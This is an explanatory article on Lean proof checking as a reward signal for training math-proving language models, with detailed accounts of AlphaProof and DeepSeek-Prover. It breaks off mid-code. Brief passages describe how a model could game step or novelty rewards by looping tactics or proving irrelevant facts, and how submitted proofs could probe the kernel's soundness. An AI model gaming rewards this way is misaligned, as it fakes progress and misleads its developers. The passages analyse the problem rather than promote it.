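# Formal proof checkers as step verifiers for problems nobody has solved

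## What a proof checker verifies, and why it needs no known solution

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and mechanically checking that each proof follows the rules of a fixed logic. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the most widely used proof assistant is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Mathematicians adopted it to check whether long arguments are correct. AI developers have since begun using it to train language models. A model writes a proof, Lean accepts or rejects it, and the result is used as a reward in training.

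Proof checkers are most attractive for problems that nobody has solved. Training a model to reason in steps requires a way to tell which steps were good, and the usual methods mostly depend on already having the solution.

### Where step labels usually come from

The simplest way to label steps is to pay people to read them. OpenAI did this for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), whose filtered dataset has about 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions. Harder mathematics needs better-trained readers. Most of the annotators for the benchmark *Hard2Verify* (2025) had advanced graduate training, and they could consult official solutions, but marking the model solutions step by step still took over 500 hours. An unsolved problem has no official solution, so the annotator has to work as a journal referee does, and referees sometimes cannot finish. Referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent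 years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, and could not certify the whole proof, as The Indian Express recalled in October 2026.

It takes less work to compare a solution's final answer with the known one and mark the whole solution right or wrong accordingly. This can't be done for unsolved problems, because they have no known answer and many of them require a proof rather than a final answer. Even when the answer is known, a match doesn't show that the steps are correct. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 solutions with correct answers scored 3 or less for the quality of their reasoning, and the paper suggests that some of these were lucky guesses.

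The most common automatic method labels a step by what tends to happen after it. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) takes a solution up to a given step, has a model write several continuations from there, and counts how many arrive at the correct answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the score of step *t* as

$$c_t = \frac{\text{number of correct continuations from step } t}{\text{number of all continuations from step } t}.$$

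Without a known answer, nobody can compute the numerator, the number of continuations that reach that answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise describes the estimate as one that "remains anchored to the final target". The scores are noisy even on solved problems. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) shows that a continuation can repair a wrong step and still reach the right answer, so the wrong step gets a good score. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adds that the labels depend heavily on which model writes the continuations.

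A second language model could grade the steps without an answer key, but someone would then have to show that its grades are reliable.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the claimed type, much as a compiler checks that a function declared to return a number does return one. The check needs the statement, the candidate proof, and the definitions, theorems and axioms they use, but it doesn't need an existing solution. Finding the right expression may take mathematicians a century, but checking it means applying fixed rules, which are the same for a homework exercise and an open problem.

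Writing such expressions by hand is laborious, so users mostly write tactics, which are commands that build the expressions for them. Stating a theorem creates a goal, which consists of a statement to prove and the hypotheses available for proving it. A tactic either fails, closes the goal, or replaces it with new goals. The proof is complete when no goals are left.

Lean's elaborator translates what the user typed into Lean's core language, running any tactics along the way. The kernel then checks the result against the rules of the logic. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel can be very small because the core language is much simpler than the one users write in. Tactics are large, complicated programs, and anybody can write new ones. But because the kernel checks the expression a tactic builds, a bug in a tactic can at worst produce a confusing error message, not a wrong proof,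 according to the manual's chapter on tactics.

Few proofs start from logic alone. Most work in Lean builds on Mathlib, the community's library of definitions and proved theorems. In June 2025, 57 early-career researchers at a workshop at the Simons Foundation helped finish a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The lemmas they added to the library became available to later users.

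### A proof, one tactic at a time

The tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* defines a number *a* as even if some *b* satisfies *a* = 2 × *b*, and proves that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof can be written as follows, with one tactic per line.

```lean
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ b, a = 2 * b

theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat)
    (h1 : IsEven a) (h2 : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) := by
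  obtain ⟨w1, hw1⟩ := h1
  obtain ⟨w2, hw2⟩ := h2
  exists w1 + w2
  rw [hw1, hw2]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before `by` is the statement. It has two hypotheses, named `h1` and `h2`, and the claim `IsEven (a + b)`. The symbol ∃ means "there exists". The tactics change the goal like this:

| Tactic | Goal before | Goal after |
|---|---|---|
| `obtain ⟨w1, hw1⟩ := h1` | `IsEven (a + b)` | the same, with the new hypothesis `hw1 : a = 2 * w1` |
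| `obtain ⟨w2, hw2⟩ := h2` | `IsEven (a + b)` | the same, with the new hypothesis `hw2 : b = 2 * w2` |
| `exists w1 + w2` | `IsEven (a + b)` | `a + b = 2 * (w1 + w2)` |
| `rw [hw1, hw2]` | `a + b = 2 * (w1 + w2)` | `2 * w1 + 2 * w2 = 2 * (w1 + w2)` |
| `rw [Nat.mul_add]` | `2 * w1 + 2 * w2 = 2 * (w1 + w2)` | no goals left |

The two `obtain` lines unpack the hypotheses. If *a* is even, there is a number whose double is *a*, and the proof can name it. The `exists` line supplies a number whose double should be *a* + *b*. The `rw` lines rewrite the goal using known equations, the last of which is the library's theorem that multiplication distributes over addition. Both sides of the equation are then identical, so `rw` closes the goal automatically.

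Suppose a model has reached the goal `a + b = 2 * (w1 + w2)` and writes `exact hw1`. The tactic `exact` offers an existing fact as a proof of the goal. But `hw1` is a proof of `a = 2 * w1`, which is a different equation, so Lean rejects the line and reports that the types do not match. Lean finds the error by comparing the two formulas, without a correct proof to refer to.

### What an accepted tactic guarantees

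The guarantee is exact, and narrower than it may look. If Lean accepts a tactic that replaces the goal *G* with the goals *G*₁, …, *G*ₙ, then proofs of all the new goals would together give a proof of *G*:

$$(G_1 \land \dots \land G_n) \rightarrow G.$$

If the tactic leaves no new goals, it has closed *G*. If it leaves some, the guarantee is only that *G* follows from them, whether or not they are true.

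To prove that some natural number *n* satisfies *n* × *n* = 49, a model may start with `exists 6`. Lean accepts the tactic and leaves the goal `6 * 6 = 49`, which is false, so the proof cannot be completed from there, although no step has failed. The step is valid because *if* 6 × 6 were 49, then some number would have the square 49. Starting with `exists 7` would have finished the proof at once, since `exists` also tries to close any trivial goal that remains.

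In a subtler example from the Lean tutorial's chapter on tactics, the goal is `2 + 3 = 5`, which a single tactic can prove. The tactic `generalize` instead replaces the 3 with an arbitrary number *x*. This leaves the goal `2 + x = 5`, which nobody can prove because the step discarded the fact that *x* was 3. The step is again valid, because a proof for every *x* would cover the case of 3.

Valid steps can also fail to advance a proof. The tactic `revert` moves a variable out of the hypotheses and into the goal, and `intro` moves it back. A model could alternate the two indefinitely, and Lean would accept every line. So if a developer rewarded a model only for accepted tactics, the model could earn its reward without getting any closer to a proof.

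A rejection means only that Lean could not process the line where it appears, and the mathematics may still be correct. *LeanPRM* (2026), a system that uses Lean to label steps written in ordinary language, gives the example of a step that uses the true fact that *x* − *y* divides *xᵐ* − *yᵐ*. The Lean line named the lemma in a form that the installed version of Mathlib did not accept, so the system labeled a sound step "incorrect".

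Lean's elaborator decides whether a single tactic succeeds. The kernel checks the complete expression, so it verifies a step only once that step is part of a finished proof. The *Lean 4 (Meta)programming Cookbook* warns people who write tactics that they are responsible for filling a goal with an expression of the right type. For well-tested tactics the difference hardly matters, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) treats every tactic that runs without an error as a verified step.

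### Unfinished proofs, axioms and partial credit

Most attempts at an open problem will be unfinished, so it matters what Lean can certify about an incomplete file. The placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. It closes any goal, and Lean compiles the file with a warning.

`sorry` relies on an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. This axiom, `sorryAx`, can prove anything. Lean has three standard axioms for ordinary mathematics. One makes equivalent statements equal, another allows an element to be chosen from any nonempty type, and the third concerns the construction of quotients. Users can declare more axioms, but Lean cannot check that they are true. The Lean manual's chapter on axioms shows the danger by declaring a false axiom and deriving 2 = 5 from it. Using `sorryAx` is tolerable only because Lean tracks which axioms each theorem depends on. The command `#print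 axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists them, including those that come in through other theorems. If `sorryAx` is on the list, the theorem or something it uses is unfinished.

This bookkeeping makes a kind of partial credit possible. Consider Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and write the even number as 2 × *k* with *k* at least 2. When *k* is itself prime the claim is easy, because 2 × *k* = *k* + *k*. Somebody who can prove that much and no more might write:

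```lean
theorem twice_prime (p : Nat) (hp : Nat.Prime p) :
    ∃ q r, Nat.Prime q ∧ Nat.Prime r ∧ 2 * p = q + r :=
  ⟨p, p, hp, hp, Nat.two_mul p⟩

theorem goldbach (k : Nat) (hk : 2 ≤ k) :
    ∃ q r, Nat.Prime q ∧ Nat.Prime r ∧ 2 * k = q + r := by
  by_cases hp : Nat.Prime k
  · exact twice_prime k hp
  · sorry
```

The kernel has checked the lemma `twice_prime`, and `sorryAx` is not among its axioms, so its proof is complete and will stay valid whatever happens to the rest of the file. The theorem `goldbach` does depend on `sorryAx`, so the file does not prove it. The file does mark exactly what is missing, which is the case where *k* is not prime.

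Such credit is worth very little in this example. The lemma is true, but it doesn't bring anyone closer to proving Goldbach's conjecture, because all the difficulty is in the line marked `sorry`. Lean can certify that a lemma is correct but can't measure whether it helps. In the Simons Foundation article, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich makes the same point about whole papers, noting that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 even though the result isn't interesting.

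### Turning verdicts into rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. An outcome reward is one number for the whole proof, usually 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. A process reward gives a number to each step. Lean's outcome reward is a stricter test than matching a known answer, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step holds. But it does not separate the good steps of a failed proof from the bad ones.

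A common way to train on such rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of *G* attempts at the same problem, and these receive the rewards *r*₁, …, *r*_G. GRPO then computes for each attempt an advantage, which says how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

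Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The method uses the group's own average as the baseline, so it doesn't need a second model to estimate how well an attempt should have done.

Suppose Lean accepts one of eight attempts. The average reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful proof gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. Every part of an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a failed proof has nine sound tactics and one bad one, training penalizes all ten equally.

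Now suppose that Lean rejects all eight. Every reward equals the average and, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, the advantages collapse to zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. This normally happens with a problem that nobody can solve. An exact checker removes the need for an answer key, but with an outcome reward alone, the model can't learn from the problem until some attempt succeeds. The ways around this are to train the model on easier problems first, break the theorem into lemmas that it can prove, or reward single tactics.

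### What the check takes for granted

The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean checks only the proof. If the tutorial had defined even numbers by `a = 2 + b`, with one symbol wrong, every number from 2 upwards would count as even. The theorem about sums would still have a proof, and Lean would accept it. Such a misformalization, a formal statement that compiles but differs in meaning from the original problem, is easy to spot in one line about even numbers but much harder to spot in a research problem that rests on dozens of definitions.

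Mathlib covers only part of mathematics. If a problem involves objects that nobody has yet defined in Lean, somebody has to define them before the checker can be used on it, and those definitions may contain errors.

Lean cannot check informal proofs, which are written in ordinary mathematical prose, and most mathematical reasoning by people and models takes that form. A model trained with rewards from Lean may learn lemma names and how particular tactics behave without getting any better at reasoning in prose.

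This works only if the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something false. For high-risk cases, the Lean manual recommends comparator, a tool that takes the statement from a trusted file, builds the submitted proof in isolation and replays it through the kernel. This helps protect against what the manual calls "malicious" submissions, which it says include AI-generated proofs that no person has reviewed. Even after that check, according to the manual, users still have to trust that the kernel's own code is correct, among other things. Programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages so that one version can check another, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. A model in training tests that code harder than an honest mathematician does, since it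 may submit millions of proofs and is rewarded for any the kernel accepts.

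## AlphaProof: training on millions of statements that came without proofs

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. It became known in July 2024, when it solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

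The method comes from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. In AlphaProof, a Lean goal replaces the board position, tactics replace moves, and a proof that Lean accepts counts as a win. Self-play in chess never runs out of games because every game starts from the same position, but each proof starts from its own statement, which somebody has to supply. *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies* (2022), an earlier use of AlphaZero's method for proof search, had already pointed this out. The method needs no example proofs, but it needs a large and varied stock of problems, some of them easy enough for learning to get started. Mathematicians had written far too few problems in Lean for that.

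### From one million problems to eighty million statements

The developers collected about 1 million problems in ordinary language and translated them into Lean with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, trained for the task. To train it, experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, and for about 50 of them they also explained how they reached the Lean version. Gemini followed those 50 explanations to write similar ones for the rest, which gave about 7,000 training examples.

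The developers then used Lean to enlarge the set. For some problems, they already had a translation they trusted. The translator produced new translations of these problems, and AlphaProof, running with little compute, tried to prove that each was equivalent to the trusted one. When it succeeded, the developers added the new translation and the reasoning behind it to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. Even so, the finished translator correctly translated only 60% of a test set of 50 olympiad problems on its first attempt.

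The developers generated many translations of each problem, and repeated the process whenever the translator improved, until they had about 80 million Lean statements. This took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, running for a day), more than the roughly 80,000 that Hubert and colleagues report for the main training on the problems.

### Why a wrong translation is still an exercise

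Suppose a problem asks for a proof that every prime greater than 2 is odd, and the translator forgets the condition "greater than 2":

```lean
theorem intended (p : Nat) (hp : Nat.Prime p) (h : 2 < p) :
    p % 2 = 1 := by sorry

theorem mistranslated (p : Nat) (hp : Nat.Prime p) :
    p % 2 = 1 := by sorry
```

Here `p % 2` is the remainder when *p* is divided by 2. The second statement is false because 2 is an even prime, but it is still a well-formed Lean statement. Its negation, that some prime is not odd, can be proved by using 2 as the example, showing that it is prime, and computing the remainder. A model that finds this proof has practised looking for a counterexample.

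AlphaProof has to be able to disprove statements as well as prove them, because a translator that is often wrong produces many false statements. A system that could only try to prove these would fail every time and learn nothing, and its developers couldn't tell the false statements from the hard ones. AlphaProof therefore chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to try to prove a statement or its negation. Someone working on an open conjecture is in much the same position, since nobody knows whether the conjecture or its negation has a proof.

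The negation has to cover the whole statement. For example, "every prime *p* is odd" is false. If AlphaProof kept *p* fixed and negated only the conclusion, it would have to prove that an arbitrary prime is not odd, which is also false. So the system moves all the hypotheses back into the goal before negating it, which gives "some prime is not odd".

Some mistranslations make poor exercises. If the translator writes two contradictory hypotheses, anything follows from them, so the proof teaches very little. Hubert and colleagues say that AlphaProof often settled incorrect statements quickly, and that some turned out to be interesting problems. Mistranslations are tolerable only in training. A proof of a mistranslated statement is no use to people who want the answer to the original problem, and this later happened with some of Paul Erdős's problems.

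None of this required a proof of any of the 80 million statements. The most the developers supplied was plausible answers to problems of the form "find all *n*", which they put into the statements because Lean can prove only a definite claim. AlphaProof did learn from human proofs of other theorems. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing the situation at some point in a proof with the tactic a person used there. This second stage took only about 10 TPU-days, and it taught the network enough Lean to finish some easy proofs on its own.

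### What the network predicts

The proof network has 3 billion parameters, which was small for a language model even in 2024. It takes as input the current goal and hypotheses, as Lean displays them in text. It outputs a policy, which is a probability distribution over tactics to try next, and a value, which is an estimate of how much work is left.

AlphaProof gives each tactic a reward of −1 until the proof is finished. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onwards, so it is −12 if twelve more tactics complete the proof. A useful tactic and a pointless one get the same reward, so this is not a process reward that distinguishes good steps from bad. It does discourage padding, because a model that alternates `revert` and `intro` lowers its return with every tactic it adds.

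A short proof need not be a trivial one, because a single tactic can do a lot of work. One problem from the 2020 olympiad gives real numbers *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* > 0 whose sum is 1, and asks for a proof that

$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1.$$

AlphaProof's proof, which Hubert and colleagues print in their supplementary information, has two tactics. The first applies a standard inequality between geometric and arithmetic means to show that the product of powers is at most *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*². The second calls `nlinarith`, a Mathlib tactic that does the algebra by searching for a way to combine known inequalities into the required one, and passes it the cubes of a few differences as hints. AlphaProof had to find the right inequality for the first tactic and the right hints for the second.

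When a tactic splits a goal into several independent goals, the natural way to count the work would be to add up the tactics for each. AlphaProof takes the minimum return instead, so a split is worth as much as its longest branch:

$$V(G_1,\dots,G_n)=\min_i V(G_i).$$

### A search tree with numbers

Suppose the goal is to prove that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every integer *n*, and the policy suggests two tactics. One rewrites *n*³ − *n* as a product. The other splits the goal into proving divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 3, which together imply divisibility by 6. The estimates of remaining work below are invented, but the rules applied to them are AlphaProof's.

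| First tactic | Goals it leaves | Tactics still needed | *V* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rewrite as a product | 6 divides (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1) | 5 | −6 | 0.951 |
| split | 2 divides *n*³ − *n*, and 3 divides *n*³ − *n* | 3 and 4 | −5 | 0.961 |

The value *V* includes the first tactic, so rewriting has the value −1 − 5 = −6, and splitting has −1 + min(−3, −4) = −5. If AlphaProof summed the branches, splitting would have −1 − 3 − 4 = −8, and rewriting would look better.

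The search turns *V* into a score between 0 and 1, writing *s* for the current situation and *a* for a tactic:

$$Q(s,a)=\gamma^{-V(s,a)-1}.$$

With the published setting γ = 0.99, splitting scores 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961 and rewriting 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. The search then follows the tactic with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c(s)\,\pi^{1/\tau}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}.$$

*N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has already tried tactic *a*, so the second term is a bonus for tactics it has rarely tried. The factor *c*(*s*) sets the size of the bonus, and π is the probability that the policy gives to the tactic. The published value of τ is 200, which nearly cancels the influence of π, since a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.997 and a probability of 0.01 becomes 0.977. The policy therefore affects the search mainly through which tactics it suggests. It suggests six at a time, and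 Lean rejects those that fail. With the published settings, the policy suggests six more at the same point only after roughly 2,150 visits.

At first, then, the search follows the split and has to choose between the two new goals. Here it reverses the rule by replacing *Q* with 1 − *Q*, so the harder goal scores higher. Divisibility by 3, which needs four tactics, scores about 0.030, and divisibility by 2, which needs three, scores about 0.020. The search favors the harder goal because the split is useless unless both goals have proofs, and work on the easy one is wasted if the hard one fails. The bonus for neglected choices makes sure that the search gets to the easy one too.

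Suppose divisibility by 3 turns out to be harder than it looked, and its estimate rises from four tactics to seven. The lower value passes back up the tree, so splitting is now worth −1 − 7 = −8 and scores 0.932. This is below the 0.951 for rewriting, so the search turns to the product. It keeps what it has found about the split and can return to it later. AlphaProof can keep one tree for the whole attempt because a proof has no opponent, whereas AlphaZero has to commit to a move before its opponent replies.

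Hubert and colleagues say that taking the minimum encourages splits into goals of balanced difficulty. Under this rule, two goals of four tactics each are worth −4, while goals of one and seven tactics are worth −7, although both pairs need a total of eight tactics. The rule also gives no credit for splitting off an easy case. The split in the Goldbach example from the previous section would use a tactic and gain nothing, because one of its two cases is as hard as the whole problem.

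### Learning from whatever succeeds

During training, a scheduler sends statements to many copies of the prover. It favors statements that are new or that the prover solves some of the time. A statement that the prover keeps failing to solve gets a tenth of the normal weight, and one that it proves every time gets a thousandth. The scheduler drops a statement once the prover has disproved it. A first attempt gets 250 simulations, each of which is one pass down the tree that ends by trying new tactics. The number of simulations grows by 17% with each recent failure, up to 16,000.

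When a search ends in a proof or a disproof, AlphaProof extracts the sequence of goals and tactics. The policy trains to predict each tactic from the goal where the prover used it, and the value trains to predict the return from that goal. AlphaProof discards failed attempts, whereas GRPO penalizes them. The search data therefore contains only goals from completed proofs and disproofs, and none is labeled as a dead end, as the false goal `6 * 6 = 49` would be. A tenth of every training batch still comes from the human proofs in Mathlib.

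Each round of training lets the prover solve statements it could not solve before, and the next round trains on those proofs. The share of the 80 million statements that AlphaProof could neither prove nor disprove shrank steadily over the main training. The network also needed less search. By the end of training, it could solve about 30% of a set of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, while earlier versions could not solve that many even with far more simulations.

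A statement adds nothing to AlphaProof's training if every search fails to prove or disprove it. AlphaProof can train without being given proofs because it can prove or disprove so many of the 80 million statements on its own. For a single very hard problem, the successful searches have to come from another source.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

The solution is to build a new training set around the one problem. In test-time reinforcement learning, Gemini writes variants of the problem in Lean, following 791 examples of how to vary a problem. The variants include special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. For the claim that 6 divides *n*³ − *n*, one variant might be that 3 divides *n*³ − *n*, and another might be the more general theorem that every prime *p* divides *nᵖ* − *n*. A separate program makes small systematic changes to the hypotheses and the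 goal. The most promising variants then become starting points for more variants, for up to 15 rounds.

One way to pick promising variants is to look for text that resembles the target. Lean checks that each variant is a well-formed statement, but nobody checks whether it is true or useful. This process produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.

AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on the variants and the target together, starting from the fully trained network. It proves or disproves the variants it can, learns from them, and keeps retrying the target until it finds a proof or the budget runs out. This helps when every attempt at the target fails, provided that AlphaProof can solve some of the variants and that solving them teaches it something it needs for the target. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that a later prover,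 Kimina-Prover, adopted the same approach.

### What the extra computing bought

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had written in Lean. The first was miniF2F, a set of school and olympiad problems, after they had removed errors from it. The second, formal-imo, contained 258 past olympiad problems, none of them plane geometry. The third was a held-out set of 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. They removed anything too similar to these problems from the 80 million training statements and excluded all Lean code from the initial pretraining.

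| System and computing per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | not reported | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| with test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| with test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was the strongest of the earlier systems in the comparison. Its miniF2F score comes from a different version of the benchmark, so the two figures in that column are not quite comparable. The Putnam figures are comparable because Hubert and colleagues rescored the earlier systems' published proofs on their own selection of problems. All these scores show how formal provers performed in 2025, so they don't indicate what provers can do now.

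Test-time training added about 15 percentage points on the olympiad problems and 17 on the Putnam problems, compared with 12 TPU-hours of search. But it used 500 TPU-days, which is 1,000 times as much computing, and the table has no search of that size. Between 2 TPU-minutes and 12 TPU-hours, search alone gained about 4 points on the olympiad set for every tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, another factor of 1,000 would have added about 12 points. Search may well flatten out before then, and Hubert and colleagues describe some problems as intractable without the extra training. Still, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from learning from variants and how much came from the additional computing.

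At an average of 500 TPU-days each, the 258 olympiad problems took about 129,000 TPU-days in total, considerably more than AlphaProof's main training. With this compute, the system solved about 38 more problems than it had with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem.

The gains were uneven across subjects. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% of those in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

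### The 2024 olympiad

The developers froze AlphaProof before the organizers released the 2024 problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges had agreed to hand translation in advance, because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve a problem once it was in Lean. One combinatorics problem was so awkward to state in Lean that the experts had not managed it by the end of the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve.

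Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof. Problem 2, for example, was to find all pairs of numbers with a certain property, and a Lean statement of it has to specify those pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 answers for each of these four problems, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. Its practice in disproving statements helped on problems 1 and 2, where it refuted 99% and 98% of the wrong answers. For problem 6 it refuted only 7%.

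AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6, and each took two to three days of test-time training. Only five contestants solved problem 6, the hardest in the contest. AlphaProof did not attempt problem 4, which was plane geometry, because Mathlib lacked many of the definitions needed to state such problems. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system built for geometry, solved problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5.

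Lean had already checked AlphaProof's proofs, but two mathematicians also marked them under the contest's rules: Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems. Both systems got full marks for every problem they solved. Together they solved four problems worth seven points each, for a score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The comparison with the contestants favors the machines, since students have two sessions of four and a half hours and no team of experts to prepare the problems.

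Gowers was impressed that the program had found a "non-obvious construction", and called this "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". But the essay *AlphaProof and the IMO* argued that anything people would consider creative was still out of reach, although it added that a formal verifier might make AlphaProof easier to scale up.

The published proofs also show that Lean's acceptance of a proof depends on the version of its library, Mathlib. In November 2025, a Lean user tried to run one of the Putnam proofs and it failed. The theorem was still true, but its proof was a list of instructions to tactics, and Mathlib's developers had since rewritten one of them. Wieser (2025), in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, pointed the user to the version the paper had relied on.

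### What overtook it, and what it left undone

The olympiad result held the record for a year. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that several AI models solved five of the six problems at the next olympiad, in July 2025, and that some of them worked in ordinary language without Lean. Castelvecchi's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026), a feature in Nature, attributes many of the advances since then to general-purpose language models with no special mathematical training.

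Hubert and colleagues say that training on AlphaProof's scale is probably beyond most academic groups, and that days of computing for a single hard problem is too much. They limit their claims to competition mathematics, which draws on a fixed and familiar set of concepts. Research often needs new concepts, and AlphaProof cannot invent a definition and add it to Mathlib. Its variants of a problem are new statements about objects that Mathlib already defines.

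## DeepSeek-Prover: splitting a theorem into subgoals that Lean checks

AlphaProof trains on hundreds of thousands of variants of a theorem it cannot prove. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, instead has its provers work on parts of the theorem. A language model proposes intermediate claims, a prover works on each one separately, and Lean checks that the claims together imply the theorem. The prover can therefore learn from a theorem it cannot yet prove in one piece.

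### Version 1.5: keeping the part that worked

AlphaProof suggests tactics at a single point in a proof and waits for Lean's response. Writing a whole proof at once takes far fewer calls to Lean, but the model has to guess what goal each tactic will leave, and one wrong guess can make every later tactic fail. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. Its 7-billion-parameter model writes a complete proof, and Lean checks it. If Lean reports an error, the system keeps only the tactics before the first error and adds the current goal as a comment, and the model writes a new ending from there.

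Suppose the model is writing the earlier proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, and its fourth line is the mistaken `exact hw1`. The system discards that line and everything after it, keeps the first three tactics, and shows the model the goal that remains, `a + b = 2 * (w1 + w2)`, so the model no longer has to predict it.

The system can also resume from earlier points, so its attempts form a tree. If only finished proofs earned a reward, the reward would almost always be 0 and couldn't guide the choice of where to continue. Version 1.5 therefore gives a reward of 1 when an attempt adds at least one new proof state (a set of goals and hypotheses) to the tree, and 0 otherwise. Alternating between `revert` and `intro` soon stops earning rewards because it returns to states already in the tree. But a model can keep reaching new states without getting closer to a proof, by proving irrelevant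 facts that each add a hypothesis.

This reward guides only the search. The developers trained the model with GRPO and an outcome reward, on about 4,500 theorems that it could already prove some of the time.

The search helped a little when the model had many attempts. Given 102,400 attempts per problem, the model solved 62.7% of the miniF2F test problems with the search and 60.2% without it. Given 3,200 attempts, the two figures were nearly equal. The best result, 63.5%, used 204,800 attempts per problem and a mixture of two prompts.

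### Version 2: a plan with gaps in it

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, to outline a proof of a theorem stated in Lean. The model first reasons about the theorem in ordinary language. It then writes a skeleton in Lean, a series of intermediate claims that each start with the keyword `have` and end in the placeholder `sorry`. The model is told to leave out the details because general-purpose models were bad at writing complete Lean proofs.

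A 7-billion-parameter prover then tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. It is much cheaper to run than DeepSeek-V3, and this stage needs many attempts. The pipeline turns every subgoal into a separate theorem, with the earlier subgoals as additional hypotheses. If *H* stands for the original hypotheses and *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ for the subgoals, the prover has to prove, for each *i*,

$$(H \land S_1 \land \dots \land S_{i-1}) \rightarrow S_i.$$

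The prover can use an earlier subgoal that hasn't been proved yet. Once the prover has proved every subgoal, the pipeline puts the proofs into the skeleton to form a complete proof for Lean to check.

### An olympiad problem in the pipeline

The theorem in the first problem of the 1992 olympiad is that if 1 < *p* < *q* < *r* are integers and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1)(*r* − 1) divides *pqr* − 1, then (*p*, *q*, *r*) is (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15). Ren and colleagues reproduce an answer from the finished version 2 model, which writes the plan, the skeleton and the proof on its own.

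The plan calls the quotient *k*. Since *p* is at least 2, *q* at least 3 and *r* at least 4,

$$k<\frac{pqr}{(p-1)(q-1)(r-1)}=\left(1+\tfrac{1}{p-1}\right)\left(1+\tfrac{1}{q-1}\right)\left(1+\tfrac{1}{r-1}\right)\le 2\cdot\tfrac32\cdot\tfrac43=4.$$

So *k* is 1, 2 or 3. The value 1 is impossible. If *k* is 2, then *p* must be 3, and the equation becomes (*q* − 4)(*r* − 4) = 11, which gives *q* = 5 and *r* = 15. If *k* is 3, then *p* must be 2, and (*q* − 3)(*r* − 3) = 5 gives *q* = 4 and *r* = 8. The model then writes a skeleton. With `Answer` as shorthand for the conclusion, it looks like this:

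```lean
def Answer (p q r : ℤ) : Prop :=
  (p, q, r) = (2, 4, 8) ∨ (p, q, r) = (3, 5, 15)

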